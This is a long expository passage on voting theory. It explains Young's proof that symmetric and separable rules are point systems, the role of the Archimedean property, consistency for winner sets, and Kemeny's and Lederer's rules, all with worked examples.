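A chain never needs more than m − 1 vectors. Subtracting the average of its entries from each vector makes the entries sum to zero, and such vectors form a space of m − 1 dimensions. A vector that is a linear combination of earlier ones never breaks a tie, so one can drop it, leaving at most m − 1 independent vectors. Merlin's presentation of Young's proof gives the same bound. Some rules need all m − 1 levels, such as the one that compares first places, then second places, and so on through place m − 1. With four alternatives, if the only ballot is cdab, this rule ranks a above b only at the third comparison.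 The last places need no comparison, because each alternative's position counts add up to the number of voters.

If all the points are rational, two chains without superfluous vectors define the same rule exactly when these changes turn one into the other. Irrational points allow other changes too. Under (1, 1/√2, 0), for example, if one alternative has p more first places and q more second places than another, their scores differ by p + q/√2, which is zero only if p and q are both zero. Alternatives therefore tie only when their position counts are identical, so adding any second vector has no effect.

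### Scores from ordered groups

Ranking by totals requires only a way to add scores and an ordering that addition preserves, so that x > y implies x + z > y + z. Mathematicians call a set with this structure a *linearly ordered abelian group*. "Group" means that subtraction is always possible, and "abelian" means that the order of adding doesn't matter. The real numbers form such a group, as do the pairs (x, y) that stand for x + yε.

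Pivato (2011), in *Variable-population voting rules*, allows scores in any linearly ordered abelian group. Unlike in Smith's setting, the outcome is a set of winners, and a ballot can be anything, not necessarily a ranking. Reinforcement, the version of separability for winner sets, requires that when two electorates have winners in common, they jointly elect exactly those winners. Pivato proves that a rule that already satisfies a form of neutrality also satisfies reinforcement exactly when it is a scoring rule with scores in such a group. Myerson had also assumed the Archimedean condition and obtained real scores.

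Pivato shows that, without neutrality, reinforcement characterises a broader class, the *balance rules*, which use a separate tally for each pair of alternatives. In an example of Myerson's, voters cast red, yellow or blue ballots. Alternative 1 beats 2 unless there are at least twice as many blue ballots as red, 2 beats 3 unless there are at least twice as many red as yellow, and 3 beats 1 unless there are at least twice as many yellow as blue. When the three colours are equally common, these comparisons form a cycle and a fourth alternative wins. Ordinary scores cannot produce such a cycle, because they rank alternatives by their totals.

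For strict rankings of m alternatives, ordered groups give no rules beyond Smith's chains of at most m − 1 vectors. They can give more when there are infinitely many possible ballots. Suppose each voter names one alternative and a whole number, and a vote with a higher number outweighs any quantity of votes with lower ones. This rule is neutral and satisfies reinforcement, but no fixed number of levels can describe it.

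The Archimedean property leads back to real numbers because of the group structure of the leads. Under a neutral scoring rule for rankings, the possible leads of a over b form an ordered group, because merging electorates adds leads and exchanging a and b on every ballot reverses them. The Archimedean property means that enough copies of any positive lead exceed any other lead. Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that every ordered group with this property is a copy of a set of real numbers under ordinary addition.

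Infinitesimals also appear in related theories. Nehring and Pivato (2013), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, study groups that vote on logically connected propositions, where the majority views can contradict one another. Their additive majority rules specify how to trade larger majorities on some propositions against smaller ones on others. To represent all of these rules, they need hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitesimals.

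### Fairness or convenience?

Myerson treats the Archimedean property as a principle of fairness and renames it "overwhelming majority" to emphasise this. Blocs of voters with the same distribution of ballots together elect whatever each elects alone. As the number of such blocs grows, any other fixed bloc becomes a vanishing share of the electorate, and Myerson holds that it should not be able to overturn their decision. At most, it may choose among alternatives they left tied. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2016), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, likewise interpret the property as meaning that a large enough majority gets its choice. They also compare it to the "Archimedean" axioms of decision theory, which usually rule out parameters infinitely more important than others.

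The fairness argument is somewhat persuasive in Young's example. After a million copies of the pair, c has a million second places and a has none, yet one extra first place for a outweighs them all. But a defender of the tie-break can reply that second places were meant only to settle ties. Plain plurality would also let the extra voter decide, since it would declare a and c tied after the same million copies. It still satisfies the Archimedean property, which applies to strict preferences and not to ties.

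A more serious weakness is that the property sets no limit on how many copies may be needed. Under the ordinary point system (1, t, 0) with t equal to one ten-billionth, the extra voter in Young's example still prevails against nine billion copies of the pair, which is eighteen billion voters.

We cannot tell from any real election whether a rule has the property. For electorates of at most n voters, (1, t, 0) with t below 1/n gives the same rankings as (1, ε, 0), because n second places are then worth less than one first place. Every generalised point system can likewise be matched by an ordinary one when the size of the electorate has an upper limit. There are then only finitely many profiles, and so finitely many possible leads, and a small enough real number can replace the infinitesimal. The property therefore guarantees very little to any actual majority. Its main effect is mathematical,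 since it makes real-valued points sufficient for all electorates at once. Dropping it changes little, because the first vector of a generalised point system settles every comparison except those it leaves tied.

Some later theorems do not need continuity. As Merlin reports, Richelson included it among the conditions for a characterisation of plurality for winner sets in 1978, and Ching proved in 1996 that the other conditions were enough. One of these requires that the winners stay the same when we remove an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. The points (1, ε, 0) violate it on Young's two ballots, acb and cba. Both voters rank c above b, but without b the ballots are ac and ca, so a and c must tie by symmetry, although c won alone before. Lepelley's characterisation of 1992 instead requires that an alternative with more than half of the first places wins.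 The rule (1, ε, 0) satisfies that condition as well as anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement, so Lepelley's theorem needs continuity to characterise plurality.

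## Young's proof for rankings, step by step

The hard half of Smith's theorem is that every symmetric and separable social welfare function ranks by points. Young proved this in four pages of *Econometrica* in 1974, and Merlin later spelled out the steps. The proof fixes two alternatives, a and b, and finds the profiles for which the function ranks a above b. Only a few numbers from each profile matter, and they can be plotted as a location in a plane or a higher-dimensional space. A straight boundary separates the locations that favour a from those that favour b, and its direction gives the points for each position.

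Three alternatives are enough to show nearly all of the proof. Profiles below list the number of voters for each ballot in the order abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba. "The rule" means any symmetric and separable social welfare function. The proof assumes nothing more about it until the Archimedean property is added near the end.

### Negative and fractional voters

Later steps subtract one profile from another, which can leave negative numbers of voters. The rule extends to such profiles because neither copying an electorate nor adding one voter for each of the six ballots changes its ranking, as the discussion of separability showed.

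Doubling the list (1/2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and adding two voters per ballot gives (3, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2). This is an electorate of eleven voters, and the original list receives its ranking. Multiplying by four and adding four voters per ballot instead gives (6, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4), which is two copies of the first electorate, so the ranking is the same. In general, any two ways of clearing the fractions and minus signs lead to electorates that differ only by copies and complete sets of ballots.

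The method that uses plurality for odd electorates and the Borda count for even ones has no such extension, because copying the electorate can change its ranking.

Separability carries over to the extended profiles, since one can clear the fractions and minus signs from two profiles at once and then merge genuine electorates. It also implies that −x reverses the ranking of x. The two profiles add up to a profile of zeros, which has the same ranking as one voter for each possible ballot, a complete tie. If a and b tie in x, they also tie in −x, because if either were strictly ahead there, the strict case of separability would put it ahead in the profile of zeros. Similarly, if a is above b in x, then b is above a in −x, since otherwise a would be ahead in the profile of zeros.

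### The position difference of a and b

For each profile, the *position difference* is a's position counts minus b's. In the nine-voter example, a has the counts (4, 0, 5) and b has (3, 6, 0), so their position difference is (1, −6, 5). This means a has one more first place than b, six fewer second places and five more third places. The entries add up to zero because a and b each appear once on every ballot. If p is a's lead in first places and q is its lead in second places, the third entry must be −p − q, so the position differences span a plane.

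A single ballot contributes one of six differences:

| Ballot | Position difference | Ballot | Position difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | (1, −1, 0) | bac | (−1, 1, 0) |
| acb | (1, 0, −1) | bca | (−1, 0, 1) |
| cab | (0, 1, −1) | cba | (0, −1, 1) |

When electorates merge, their differences add. Every pair of rational numbers p and q occurs, because p voters with the ranking acb and q voters with the ranking cab produce that pair.

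### Four profiles that force a tie

The central step is to show that a and b must tie whenever their position difference is (0, 0, 0). Four small profiles do most of the work:

| Ballots | Profile | Relabelling that leaves the profile unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | a becomes b, b becomes c, c becomes a |
| acb, bac, cba | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | a becomes b, b becomes c, c becomes a |
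| acb, bca | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | a and b change places |
| cab, cba | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | a and b change places |

In the two pairs, the rule cannot rank a above b, because exchanging a and b would then have to put b above a, yet the exchange only reorders the same two ballots. In the two trios, all candidates tie by symmetry, as shown at the start for the cyclic rankings abc, bca and cab.

Every profile with zero difference is a combination of these four. Requiring p and q to be zero imposes two independent conditions on a profile's six numbers, leaving a four-dimensional space. The four profiles are independent, because only one trio contains abc, only the other contains bac, and the two pairs have no ballot in common. For example, the electorate abc, bac is the sum of both trios minus both pairs. Copying, subtracting and merging profiles preserve ties, so a and b tie in every profile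 with zero difference.

With m alternatives, the profiles with zero difference form a space of m! − (m − 1) dimensions, which is 21 for four alternatives. Merlin finds enough independent profiles in the same two ways. Each ballot that places neither a nor b last gives a trio, by rotating a, b and the last-placed alternative: abcd goes with bdca and dacb. The remaining ballots form pairs that differ by exchanging a and b, sometimes together with two other alternatives, as acdb and bdca do. For four alternatives this gives twelve trios and nine independent pairs. (Merlin counts (m − 1)! ballots that place neither a nor b last, which is right only for m = 3. The correct number is (m − 2)(m − 1)!.)

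### What this step needs from each condition

Without anonymity, the pairs need not tie. The earlier method triples the chair's plurality vote, so if the chair votes acb and another member votes bca, a leads b by 3 to 1, although each has one first and one third place. Neutrality is also necessary. A rule that gives an extra point to a on every ballot is anonymous, separable and Archimedean, but it puts a above b in the same two-voter profile.

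The argument from trios also requires the outcome to be a ranking. Majority voting between pairs can produce cycles. In the trio abc, bca, cab, it puts a above b, b above c and c above a, each by 2 to 1.

*Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* contains a theorem about this case, in which rules compare two options at a time and need not be transitive. If such a rule is symmetric, separable and Archimedean, each ballot adds a number d(i, j) to a's lead over b, where i and j are the positions of a and b on that ballot and d(j, i) = −d(i, j). Majority voting is the rule with d(1, 2) = d(1, 3) = d(2, 3) = 1.

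Transitivity lets us turn these pair scores into points for single positions. In the trio, abc contributes d(1, 2), cab contributes d(2, 3) and bca contributes −d(1, 3). Transitivity requires the three to add up to zero, so d(1, 3) = d(1, 2) + d(2, 3). If third place earns zero points, second place d(2, 3) and first place d(1, 3), every pair score is the difference between two positions' points. Majority voting doesn't satisfy the equation, because its d(1, 2), d(2, 3) and d(1, 3) all equal 1.

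The step that combines the ties needs separability, as instant runoff shows. Under that rule, all three alternatives tie among three voters with rankings abc, bca and cab, and a and b tie between two voters with rankings abc and bac. When the two groups are merged, c has only one first place and drops out, and a then beats b by 3 to 2, even though a and b each have two first places, two second places and one third place.

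Any method that always elects the Condorcet winner also picks a here, since a beats each rival by 3 to 2. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) proves that five voters are enough for every such method that is anonymous and neutral to violate reinforcement.

### Only the difference matters

Suppose two profiles x and y have the same position difference for a and b. Then x − y has position difference zero, so a and b tie in it. Since x is the sum of y and x − y, a and b have the same order in x as in y, by separability. So the order of a and b depends only on their position difference.

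The nine-voter profile shows how much this simplifies matters. Its difference, (1, −6, 5), is also the difference of a seven-voter electorate with one acb ballot and six cba ballots. The four profiles connect the two electorates:

(4, 0, 0, 3, 0, 2) = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 6) + 4 × (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) − 4 × (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) − (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

Every term after the first on the right is a multiple of a profile in which a and b tie, so every symmetric and separable rule orders a and b the same way for the nine voters as for the seven. Under plurality, a leads by one first place in both. Under the Borda count, b leads by four points in both, with 12 to 8 among the nine and 6 to 2 among the seven. The equivalence covers only a and b. Alternative c has six first places among the seven voters and two among the nine, so under plurality it beats a among the seven and loses to a among the nine.

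### Two convex sets

Let A be the set of differences for which the rule ranks a above b, and B the set for which it ranks b above a. Exchanging a and b on every ballot reverses the sign of every difference, so B is the reflection of A through the origin. If both sets are empty, a and b always tie. By neutrality, every other pair also ties, so the rule is constant. Otherwise, neither set is empty.

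A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members. Separability gives A this property for points a rational fraction of the way along the segment. Suppose two electorates each put a above b. Merging one copy of the first with two copies of the second gives an electorate that also puts a above b, and its difference, divided by three, lies two thirds of the way from the first electorate's difference to the second's. Other numbers of copies reach every other rational fraction, but never an irrational one. Young calls such sets *Q-convex*, after the usual symbol for the rational numbers.

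If filling in the irrational mixtures of A added rational differences that belong to B, the sets would overlap. Young proved in a lemma that the filled-in set contains no rational differences beyond those already in A.

This holds because the weights in a mixture solve linear equations. When the members of A and the mixture itself are rational, the coefficients are rational too, so every real solution has rational solutions arbitrarily close to it. We can therefore replace positive irrational weights with positive rational ones that give the same mixture, which puts it in A. A second lemma shows that adding to A all the differences that its members approach produces an ordinary convex set, the *closure* of A.

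By the strict case of separability, ties cannot fill a disc in the plane, however small. If they did, we could move from the disc's centre towards some member of A and stop while still inside the disc. The difference we reached would be a mixture of a tie and a win for a, so a would be ahead, but every difference in the disc would be a tie. The closures of A and B therefore cover the plane.

Without the strict case, a rule can have thick regions of ties. Merlin describes a result for winner sets that Saari published in 1991. Saari required only that two electorates with exactly the same winners keep those winners when they merge. This condition still makes the relevant sets convex, but it allows threshold rules, such as a version of plurality in which an alternative loses only if another has 10% more votes. Under that rule, two alternatives with 50 votes each both win, and they still both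 win at 51 to 50.

### The line between them

The interiors of the two closures cannot overlap, because an overlap would contain a rational difference and, by Young's lemma, that difference would belong to both A and B. By the *separation theorem*, a straight line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions) separates any two convex sets whose interiors are non-empty and disjoint. Because B is the mirror image of A through the origin, the line passes through the origin. Each closure lies on its own side and the two together cover the plane, so each fills its half-plane. By the lemma again, every rational difference strictly on A's side of the line belongs to A.

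Let s = (s1, s2, s3) be the direction perpendicular to the line, pointing towards A. A difference (d1, d2, d3) lies on A's side exactly when

s1d1 + s2d2 + s3d3 > 0.

The left-hand side is a's point total minus b's when first, second and third place earn s1, s2 and s3 points. The perpendicular is therefore the point vector, so proving that a line exists also proves that the points exist.

The entries of the vector (s1, s2, s3) add up to zero because it lies in the plane of differences. Adding the same constant to each entry gives the familiar scoring vectors. The Borda count, for instance, appears as (1, 0, −1) instead of (2, 1, 0). In terms of p and q, the condition is (s1 − s3)p + (s2 − s3)q > 0, which defines a half-plane for each rule. For the nine voters, p is 1 and q is −6.

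| Points | a finishes above b when | a's lead over b among the nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), plurality | p > 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0), Borda count | 2p + q > 0 | −4 |
| (1, 1, 0), antiplurality | p + q > 0 | −5 |
| (1, 2, 0) | p + 2q > 0 | −11 |

Drawn to scale, the six single-ballot differences are the corners of a regular hexagon around the origin, in the order abc, acb, cab, bac, bca, cba. The plurality line runs through cab and cba, since voters who put c first do not affect a's lead over b in first places. Turning the line gives the Borda count and then antiplurality, where the line runs through abc and bac. Turning it further gives rules such as (1, 2, 0), which place the ballot abc on b's side. The proof requires the line to pass through the origin but does not restrict its angle.

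Ridenour and Senesi (2016), in *The Euclidean Geometry of Cardinal Welfare Functions*, draw a similar picture in the space of profiles, where each ballot has its own axis. The Borda count compares a and b by multiplying each entry of the profile by a's lead over b on that ballot, given by (1, 2, −1, −2, 1, −1), and adding the products. For the nine voters this gives 4 − 6 − 2 = −4, the same lead as before.

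They prove that every neutral rule whose scores are linear in the profile is positional, so their theorem assumes the additivity that Young derives from separability. They also prove that two vectors define the same half-space only if one is a positive multiple of the other. In Young's proof, this makes the point vector unique up to the changes of scale and shift described at the start, because the wedge between two different lines would contain rational differences for which the two rules give different results.

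### On the boundary

The separation theorem does not determine how a and b are ranked on the line itself. For some rules, such as the one with scores (1, 1/√2, 0), this doesn't matter, because the line contains no rational difference except the origin, where a and b tie.

Other lines contain further rational differences, all multiples of a single one. On the plurality line, p = 0 and each multiple is a value of q. Separability and neutrality still apply. If a finishes above b at q = 1, copying puts a ahead at every positive q and neutrality puts b ahead at every negative q, so the rule is plurality with ties broken in favor of the alternative with more second places. If b finishes above a at q = 1, ties go to the alternative with fewer second places. If they tie at q = 1, they tie along the whole line, and the rule is ordinary plurality. So each boundary of this type belongs to exactly three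 rules.

With more alternatives, the boundary has m − 2 dimensions, and the same argument repeats inside it. A lower-dimensional hyperplane separates two convex sets in the boundary, and the vector perpendicular to it is the next tie-breaking vector. Each round removes one dimension, so there are at most m − 1 vectors, and the result is a generalised point system.

The Archimedean property ends the process after the first vector. Suppose a finishes above b for some electorate V on the boundary, and let W be an electorate strictly on b's side. Adding copies of V to W moves the difference parallel to the line, so b stays ahead however many copies are added. This contradicts the property, so every difference on the boundary is a tie. Merlin reaches the same conclusion using continuity. Differences on the boundary are limits of differences on both sides, so each alternative finishes at least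 as high as the other.

With two alternatives, continuity is unnecessary. The position difference is then (p, −p), so all differences lie on a line and the only boundary point is p = 0, where symmetry forces a tie. Ninjbat (2012) also showed in *Remarks on Young's theorem* that continuity is redundant in Young's axioms in this case.

A rule that must always name a single winner has to break ties on the boundary, so it cannot be continuous there. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025), where ballots are intervals on a line, uses a version of continuity that applies in full only when the winner of the copied electorate lies to the right of the other electorate's winner. This condition also determines how the rule breaks ties.

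### From one pair to every pair

So far the points apply only to a and b. For any other pair x, y, some relabelling turns a into x and b into y. The position counts of a and b then become those of x and y, so by neutrality the same vectors determine how x and y are ranked. The rule therefore uses one list of points, or one chain of lists, for all comparisons and ranks the alternatives by total points.

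This step is easy only because any pair of alternatives can be relabelled as any other pair. This is not true of pairs of committees. With two seats, the committees ab and ac share a member but ab and cd share none, so no relabelling turns the first pair into the second. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* therefore could not simply reuse Young's proof. It first compares committees that differ in a single member, where the problem closely resembles the one for a and b, and then handles the other pairs by induction through an intermediate committee.

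### What convexity saves

Merlin finds Young's proof shorter and clearer than Smith's, and also values the link it makes between scoring rules and convex sets, which earlier work had not made. The comparison of length slightly favors Young, since the two lemmas about rational mixtures come from the 1975 article and the separation theorem comes from general mathematics. Young's proof is still shorter, though, because Smith's relies on least upper bounds, and the theorem on pairwise comparison of committees shows what that approach involves.

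The proof of that theorem starts from a reference ballot, say acb, and measures every other ballot against it. To weigh a bac voter, one finds the least upper bound of the ratios of acb voters to bac voters at which b stays ahead of a. Under the Borda count, an acb ballot puts a two points ahead of b and a bac ballot puts b one point ahead of a, so the bound is 1/2. The proof must then show that the bounds from above and below agree, and that the weights of different ballots add up. The separating line instead gives all the weights at once, already consistent with one another.

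Convexity also made the method usable for other rules. Merlin notes that Young and Arthur Levenglick used the same technique in 1978 to characterise Kemeny's rule, and that the geometry of the proof anticipated Saari's later work on voting. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) applies the technique to rules that select whole rankings. Each possible output ranking has its own region of profiles, which is Q-convex by reinforcement, and a hyperplane separates each pair of regions. These hyperplanes lie in the full space of m! ballots, because the reduction to position differences requires a and b to tie whenever their position counts agree. Kemeny's rule violates this condition, since it ranks a strictly above b in the five-voter electorate above.

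## From rankings to winners

Smith's theorem assumes that a rule ranks every alternative, but most elections only pick winners. In *Social Choice Scoring Functions* (1975), Young proved a matching theorem for social choice functions. Its conditions do not refer to the losing alternatives, so its proof needs a step that the proof for rankings does not.

### Consistency for winner sets

A social choice function is *consistent* if, whenever two disjoint electorates V and W share at least one winner, the winners in V ∪ W are exactly the alternatives that win in both V and W. If V and W share no winner, the condition does not constrain the winners in V ∪ W.

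A *scoring function* elects the alternatives with the most points. It is consistent because leads add up when electorates merge, which is also why a point system is separable. The same argument works when further vectors break ties.

Young's theorem has the same two levels as Smith's:

- The scoring functions, with or without a chain of tie-breaking vectors, are the only social choice functions that are both symmetric and consistent.
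- The continuous ones among them are exactly those that need only a single vector.

Continuity here means that if *V* elects *a* alone, then for every *W*, adding enough copies of *V* to *W* makes *a* the only winner. The points may again be any real numbers, and higher positions need not earn more than lower ones.

Every separable social welfare function has consistent winners. If x is at the top in both V and W, separability keeps x at least level with every other alternative in the union, and strictly above any that it beat in either part. It is harder to determine whether a rule with consistent winners must be a scoring rule on that basis alone.

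### What the winners leave out

Under the Borda count, a lone abc voter elects a and a lone bac voter elects b. Together they elect both, with three points each. A group of two acb voters and one cab voter elects a, by five points to c's four. A group of two bca voters and one cba voter elects b, also by five points to c's four. When the two groups merge, c wins with eight points to five each for a and b.

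In both cases the separate winners are a and b, but the two merged electorates elect different alternatives. Collective rankings would distinguish the cases, because c finishes last in each one-voter electorate and second in each group of three.

The ranking proof relied on small profiles in which a and b must tie, such as cab with cba. Adding such a pair never changes the order of a and b. For a social choice function, symmetry implies only that a and b both win or both lose in this profile. Under plurality they both lose, and if we add enough copies of the pair to any electorate, c becomes the sole winner and the outcome no longer shows how a and b compare. The proof for social choice functions therefore has to handle all the alternatives at once. It works with the full table of position counts, which has one row for each alternative and one column for each position.

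### The table of position counts decides

This step proves that two electorates with the same table of position counts always have the same winners. The proof starts with electorates in which every alternative has the same position counts, and shows that all the alternatives must win.

The four ballots abcd, badc, cdab and dcba put each alternative once in each position. Relabelling would show that all four alternatives tie, but the following argument works for any electorate in which each alternative appears equally often in every position. Some alternative wins, say a. Applying each of the six permutations of b, c and d to the ballots gives six electorates. By neutrality a wins in all six, so by consistency the winners in the merged electorate are exactly the alternatives that win in every one of the six.

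Across the six electorates, the ballot abcd becomes the six ballots with a first, badc becomes the six with a second, and the other two become the six with a third and the six with a last. The 24 voters in the merged electorate therefore cast each possible ballot once, so by symmetry all four alternatives win. This means all four must have won in each of the six electorates, including the original one.

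The rest of the proof uses subtraction, which extends to social choice functions as it did to rankings. If profiles x and y have the same table, x − y has a table of zeros. Adding the same number of voters for every ballot turns x − y into an electorate with equal position counts, so every candidate wins in x − y. Since x is the sum of y and x − y, x has the same winners as y by consistency.

With three alternatives, a profile's table contains almost as much information as the profile itself. The only way to change the profile without changing its table is to exchange copies of the trio abc, bca, cab for an equal number of copies of the trio acb, bac, cba. With four alternatives, 24 numbers describe a profile, but the tables form a space of only ten dimensions.

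The table of a single ballot contains one 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so in the table of n voters every row and every column adds up to n. In the form needed here, the *Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem* gives the converse, that any table of non-negative whole numbers whose rows and columns all add up to n is the sum of n single-ballot tables. For example, the rows (2, 0, 1) for a, (1, 1, 1) for b and (0, 2, 1) for c are the position counts of the ballots abc, acb and bca. If we also allow fractions and negative entries, the tables whose rows and columns all have the same sum form a vector space of dimension (m − 1)² + 1.

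The convexity argument of the previous section then applies in this space, with one region of tables for each alternative that wins there. A hyperplane between the regions for a and b assigns a weight to every alternative in every position, including other alternatives such as c. By symmetry, we can remove c's weights by averaging over all relabellings that keep a and b fixed or exchange them, reversing the sign for those that exchange them. The averaged hyperplane still separates the two regions, but c's weights cancel, and b's weights become the negatives of a's. This leaves one number for each position, and these numbers form the point vector.

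### The ranking behind the winners

Young remarked that a symmetric and consistent social choice function in effect orders all the alternatives. The point totals rank the losers too, although none of the conditions is about losers.

This ranking can be recovered from the function's choice of winners alone. In the nine-voter example, the Borda count elects b with 12 points, while a has 8 and c has 7. To compare a with c, add an electorate that treats a and c alike and puts b at a disadvantage, such as one acb voter and one cab voter. Each such pair gives a and c three points each and b none. After two pairs, a has 14 points, c has 13 and b has 12, so a wins alone and therefore ranks above c. A suitable electorate exists for every scoring function except the constant one.

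The same device derives Smith's theorem from Young's. The winners of a symmetric and separable social welfare function are consistent, so some chain of point vectors determines them. If that chain is constant, all alternatives always tie. Otherwise, to find the order of two losers, we add an electorate that treats them alike and puts both above the rest in the combined ranking. By separability their order stays the same, and since one or both of them now win, the point vectors determine that order.

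The ranking proof assumed transitivity, and its trio step depended on it. Here the only assumption about the form of the outcome is that somebody always wins, and a transitive ranking follows. However, a rule with consistent winners need not rank the losers by the points that determine the winners. For example, a social welfare function could put the plurality winners first and order the others by the Borda count. Its winners would be consistent, but it is not a generalised point system, so by Smith's theorem it is not separable.

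### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, a symmetric and consistent social choice function is majority rule, its reverse, or the constant rule, which always gives a tie. A single voter who ranks a above b elects a, elects b, or produces a tie, and this case determines all the others because opposite ballots cancel. The reverse of majority rule elects the alternative with fewer supporters and is the scoring function with s2 > s1.

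As noted above, Ninjbat shows that continuity is redundant in this case. The article also shows that the remaining axioms still characterise the rule when voters may be indifferent, and it derives a version of May's theorem from that result. May's theorem adds to symmetry and consistency the requirement that extra support break a tie in an alternative's favour, which excludes both the reversed rule and the constant one.

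Ninjbat also found that neutrality and a cancellation property are interchangeable in these results. If cancellation means that equal numbers of opposite votes produce a tie, an example shows why. Suppose a lone ab voter elects only a. If a were also among the winners for a lone ba voter, then by consistency the two voters together would elect only a, but cancellation requires a tie. So the ba voter elects only b, as neutrality would require.

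### Kemeny's rule

For social preference functions, which return a set of strict rankings, the merging condition has two versions. One is consistency applied to whole rankings, which earlier sections called reinforcement, and the other is separability for each pair.

Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, satisfies the first but not the second. He wanted a consensus among experts who had ranked the same alternatives, so he looked for the ranking closest to theirs. Each ballot gives a possible ranking one point for every pair of alternatives that both order the same way, and takes away one point for every pair they order differently. The rankings with the highest total win. Because these totals add up across electorates, Kemeny's rule is consistent for rankings, by the same argument as for scoring functions.

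In one example where separability fails, the first group has three abc voters and two bca voters, and the second has four acb, three bac and three cba voters.

| Output ranking | First group (5 voters) | Second group (10 voters) | All 15 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| acb | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| bac | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| bca | 3 | −6 | −3 |
| cab | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| cba | −7 | 2 | −5 |

The first group chooses abc and the second acb, so both put a above b. All fifteen voters together choose bac, which neither group chose but both rated fairly well. This is compatible with consistency for rankings, because the two groups share no winning ranking.

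Both groups also have a in first place, and the union puts b there. So choosing the alternatives at the top of Kemeny's rankings is not a consistent social choice function. Young and Levenglick (1977) explained the difference between the two kinds of consistency in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*. If two committees agree on their first choice but not on the order of the rest, consistency for winners requires the merged committee to keep that first choice, but consistency for rankings does not apply. Young and Levenglick also noted that a rule can have consistent winners without having consistent rankings. One of their examples always puts a Borda winner first, so its winners are consistent, but it orders the other two alternatives by counting particular ballots, and its sets of rankings are not consistent.

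Boehmer and colleagues call the condition on first places "reinforcement at the top" and state it separately from reinforcement for whole rankings.

The gap lets Kemeny's rule respect majorities. Young and Levenglick proved that no consistent social choice function elects exactly the alternatives that lose no head-to-head vote whenever such alternatives exist. Their argument, unlike Zwicker's, does not use symmetry. Suppose the three voters abc, bca and cab elect a, perhaps among others, renaming the alternatives if necessary. These voters prefer c to a by 2 to 1. Now suppose four acb voters and three cab voters join them. These seven must elect a alone, because a beats c by 4 to 3 and b by 7 to 0. By consistency, all ten voters elect a alone. But among the ten, a and c tie at 5 to 5 and both beat b, so the function should elect both.

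For sets of rankings, by contrast, they proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral and consistent function that satisfies a Condorcet condition. Under this condition, no alternative in a winning ranking may stand directly above one that beats it head to head, and if two neighbours tie head to head, swapping them must give another winning ranking. Lederer warns that later authors often misstate the theorem by requiring only that a Condorcet winner come first, which is a weaker condition.

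### Scores for pairs of positions

Many functions besides Kemeny's rule and the scoring rules satisfy consistency for rankings. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* notes that this holds for any function that gives points to each output ranking according to each ballot and picks the ranking with the highest total. For example, the squared Kemeny rule squares the number of pairs on which each ballot differs from an output ranking, and picks the ranking with the smallest sum. Singling out smaller classes requires a condition that connects the outcomes for different sets of alternatives.

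Lederer's theorem of 2024 uses such a condition. Voters always rank all m alternatives, and the social preference function returns winning rankings for every *feasible set*, the subset of alternatives still available. A *bivariate scoring rule* has a number s(i, j) for each pair of positions, with s(j, i) = −s(i, j). A voter with x in position i and y in position j adds s(i, j) to the score of every ranking of the feasible set that puts x above y, and the rankings with the highest score win. Lederer requires s(i, j) ≥ 0 when i is the higher position, and s(i, j) > 0 for at least one such pair.

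The committee theorem in the previous section used these same pair scores, written d(i, j), to decide each pair separately, which could produce cycles. Here the scores decide between whole rankings, so the outcome is always transitive. Kemeny's rule has s(i, j) = 1 for every i < j, and a positional scoring rule has s(i, j) = si − sj.

Lederer compares three such rules on the seven voters of the earlier Borda example, with d in place of x: three abcd, two bcda and two cdab. The feasible set is {a, b, c}. Borda points on the full ballots again give the ranking cba. Kemeny's rule chooses the opposite, abc, because a beats b and b beats c by 5 to 2, while c beats a only by 4 to 3. The third rule weights each pair by the cube of the distance between the two positions. The two bcda voters rank b three places above a and contribute 27 points each for b over a, against one point each from the other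 five voters for a over b, so b leads a by 49. The two cdab voters give c the same lead over b, and the rule chooses cba.

The theorem states that a social preference function is a bivariate scoring rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, continuity, reinforcement, faithfulness and local agenda consistency. Reinforcement is consistency for rankings, applied to each feasible set. *Local agenda consistency* requires that if some alternatives form an unbroken block in a winning ranking, their order within the block is a winning ranking when only they are feasible. Otherwise one could put the block in a better order without moving any other alternative.

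Kemeny's rule meets this condition in the seven-voter example. Its ranking abc places a above b and b above c, which matches the majority preference on each pair. A majority prefers c to a, but the condition does not apply to that pair because a and c are not adjacent in the ranking and so do not form a block.

Lederer's proof begins with feasible sets of two alternatives, where there are only two possible rankings and one hyperplane between them. This hyperplane gives the numbers s(i, j). For longer rankings, the proof uses the fact from linear programming that a solution is optimal if no neighbouring solution is better. A ranking's neighbours may differ from it in several pairs at once, and these cases are the most technical part of the proof.

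None of the conditions follows from the others. The function that returns every ranking chosen by either the Borda count or Kemeny's rule violates only reinforcement. The Borda count with ties broken by Kemeny's rule violates only continuity.

### Adding or removing alternatives

Full *agenda consistency*, mentioned earlier with Smith's theorem, drops the restriction to blocks. If any alternatives are deleted from the winning rankings, the results must be exactly the winning rankings of the remaining alternatives. Kemeny's rule violates this condition because it can rank a above c when b is available, but c above a when a and c are the only alternatives.

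Adding agenda consistency leaves exactly the positional scoring rules, by the trio argument of the previous section. Let three voters rotate a, b and c through positions i < j < k. Agenda consistency requires a ranking of a, b and c that contains all three two-way outcomes. Unless s(i, k) = s(i, j) + s(j, k), those outcomes form a cycle and no such ranking exists. As before, this equation turns the pair scores into points for single positions.

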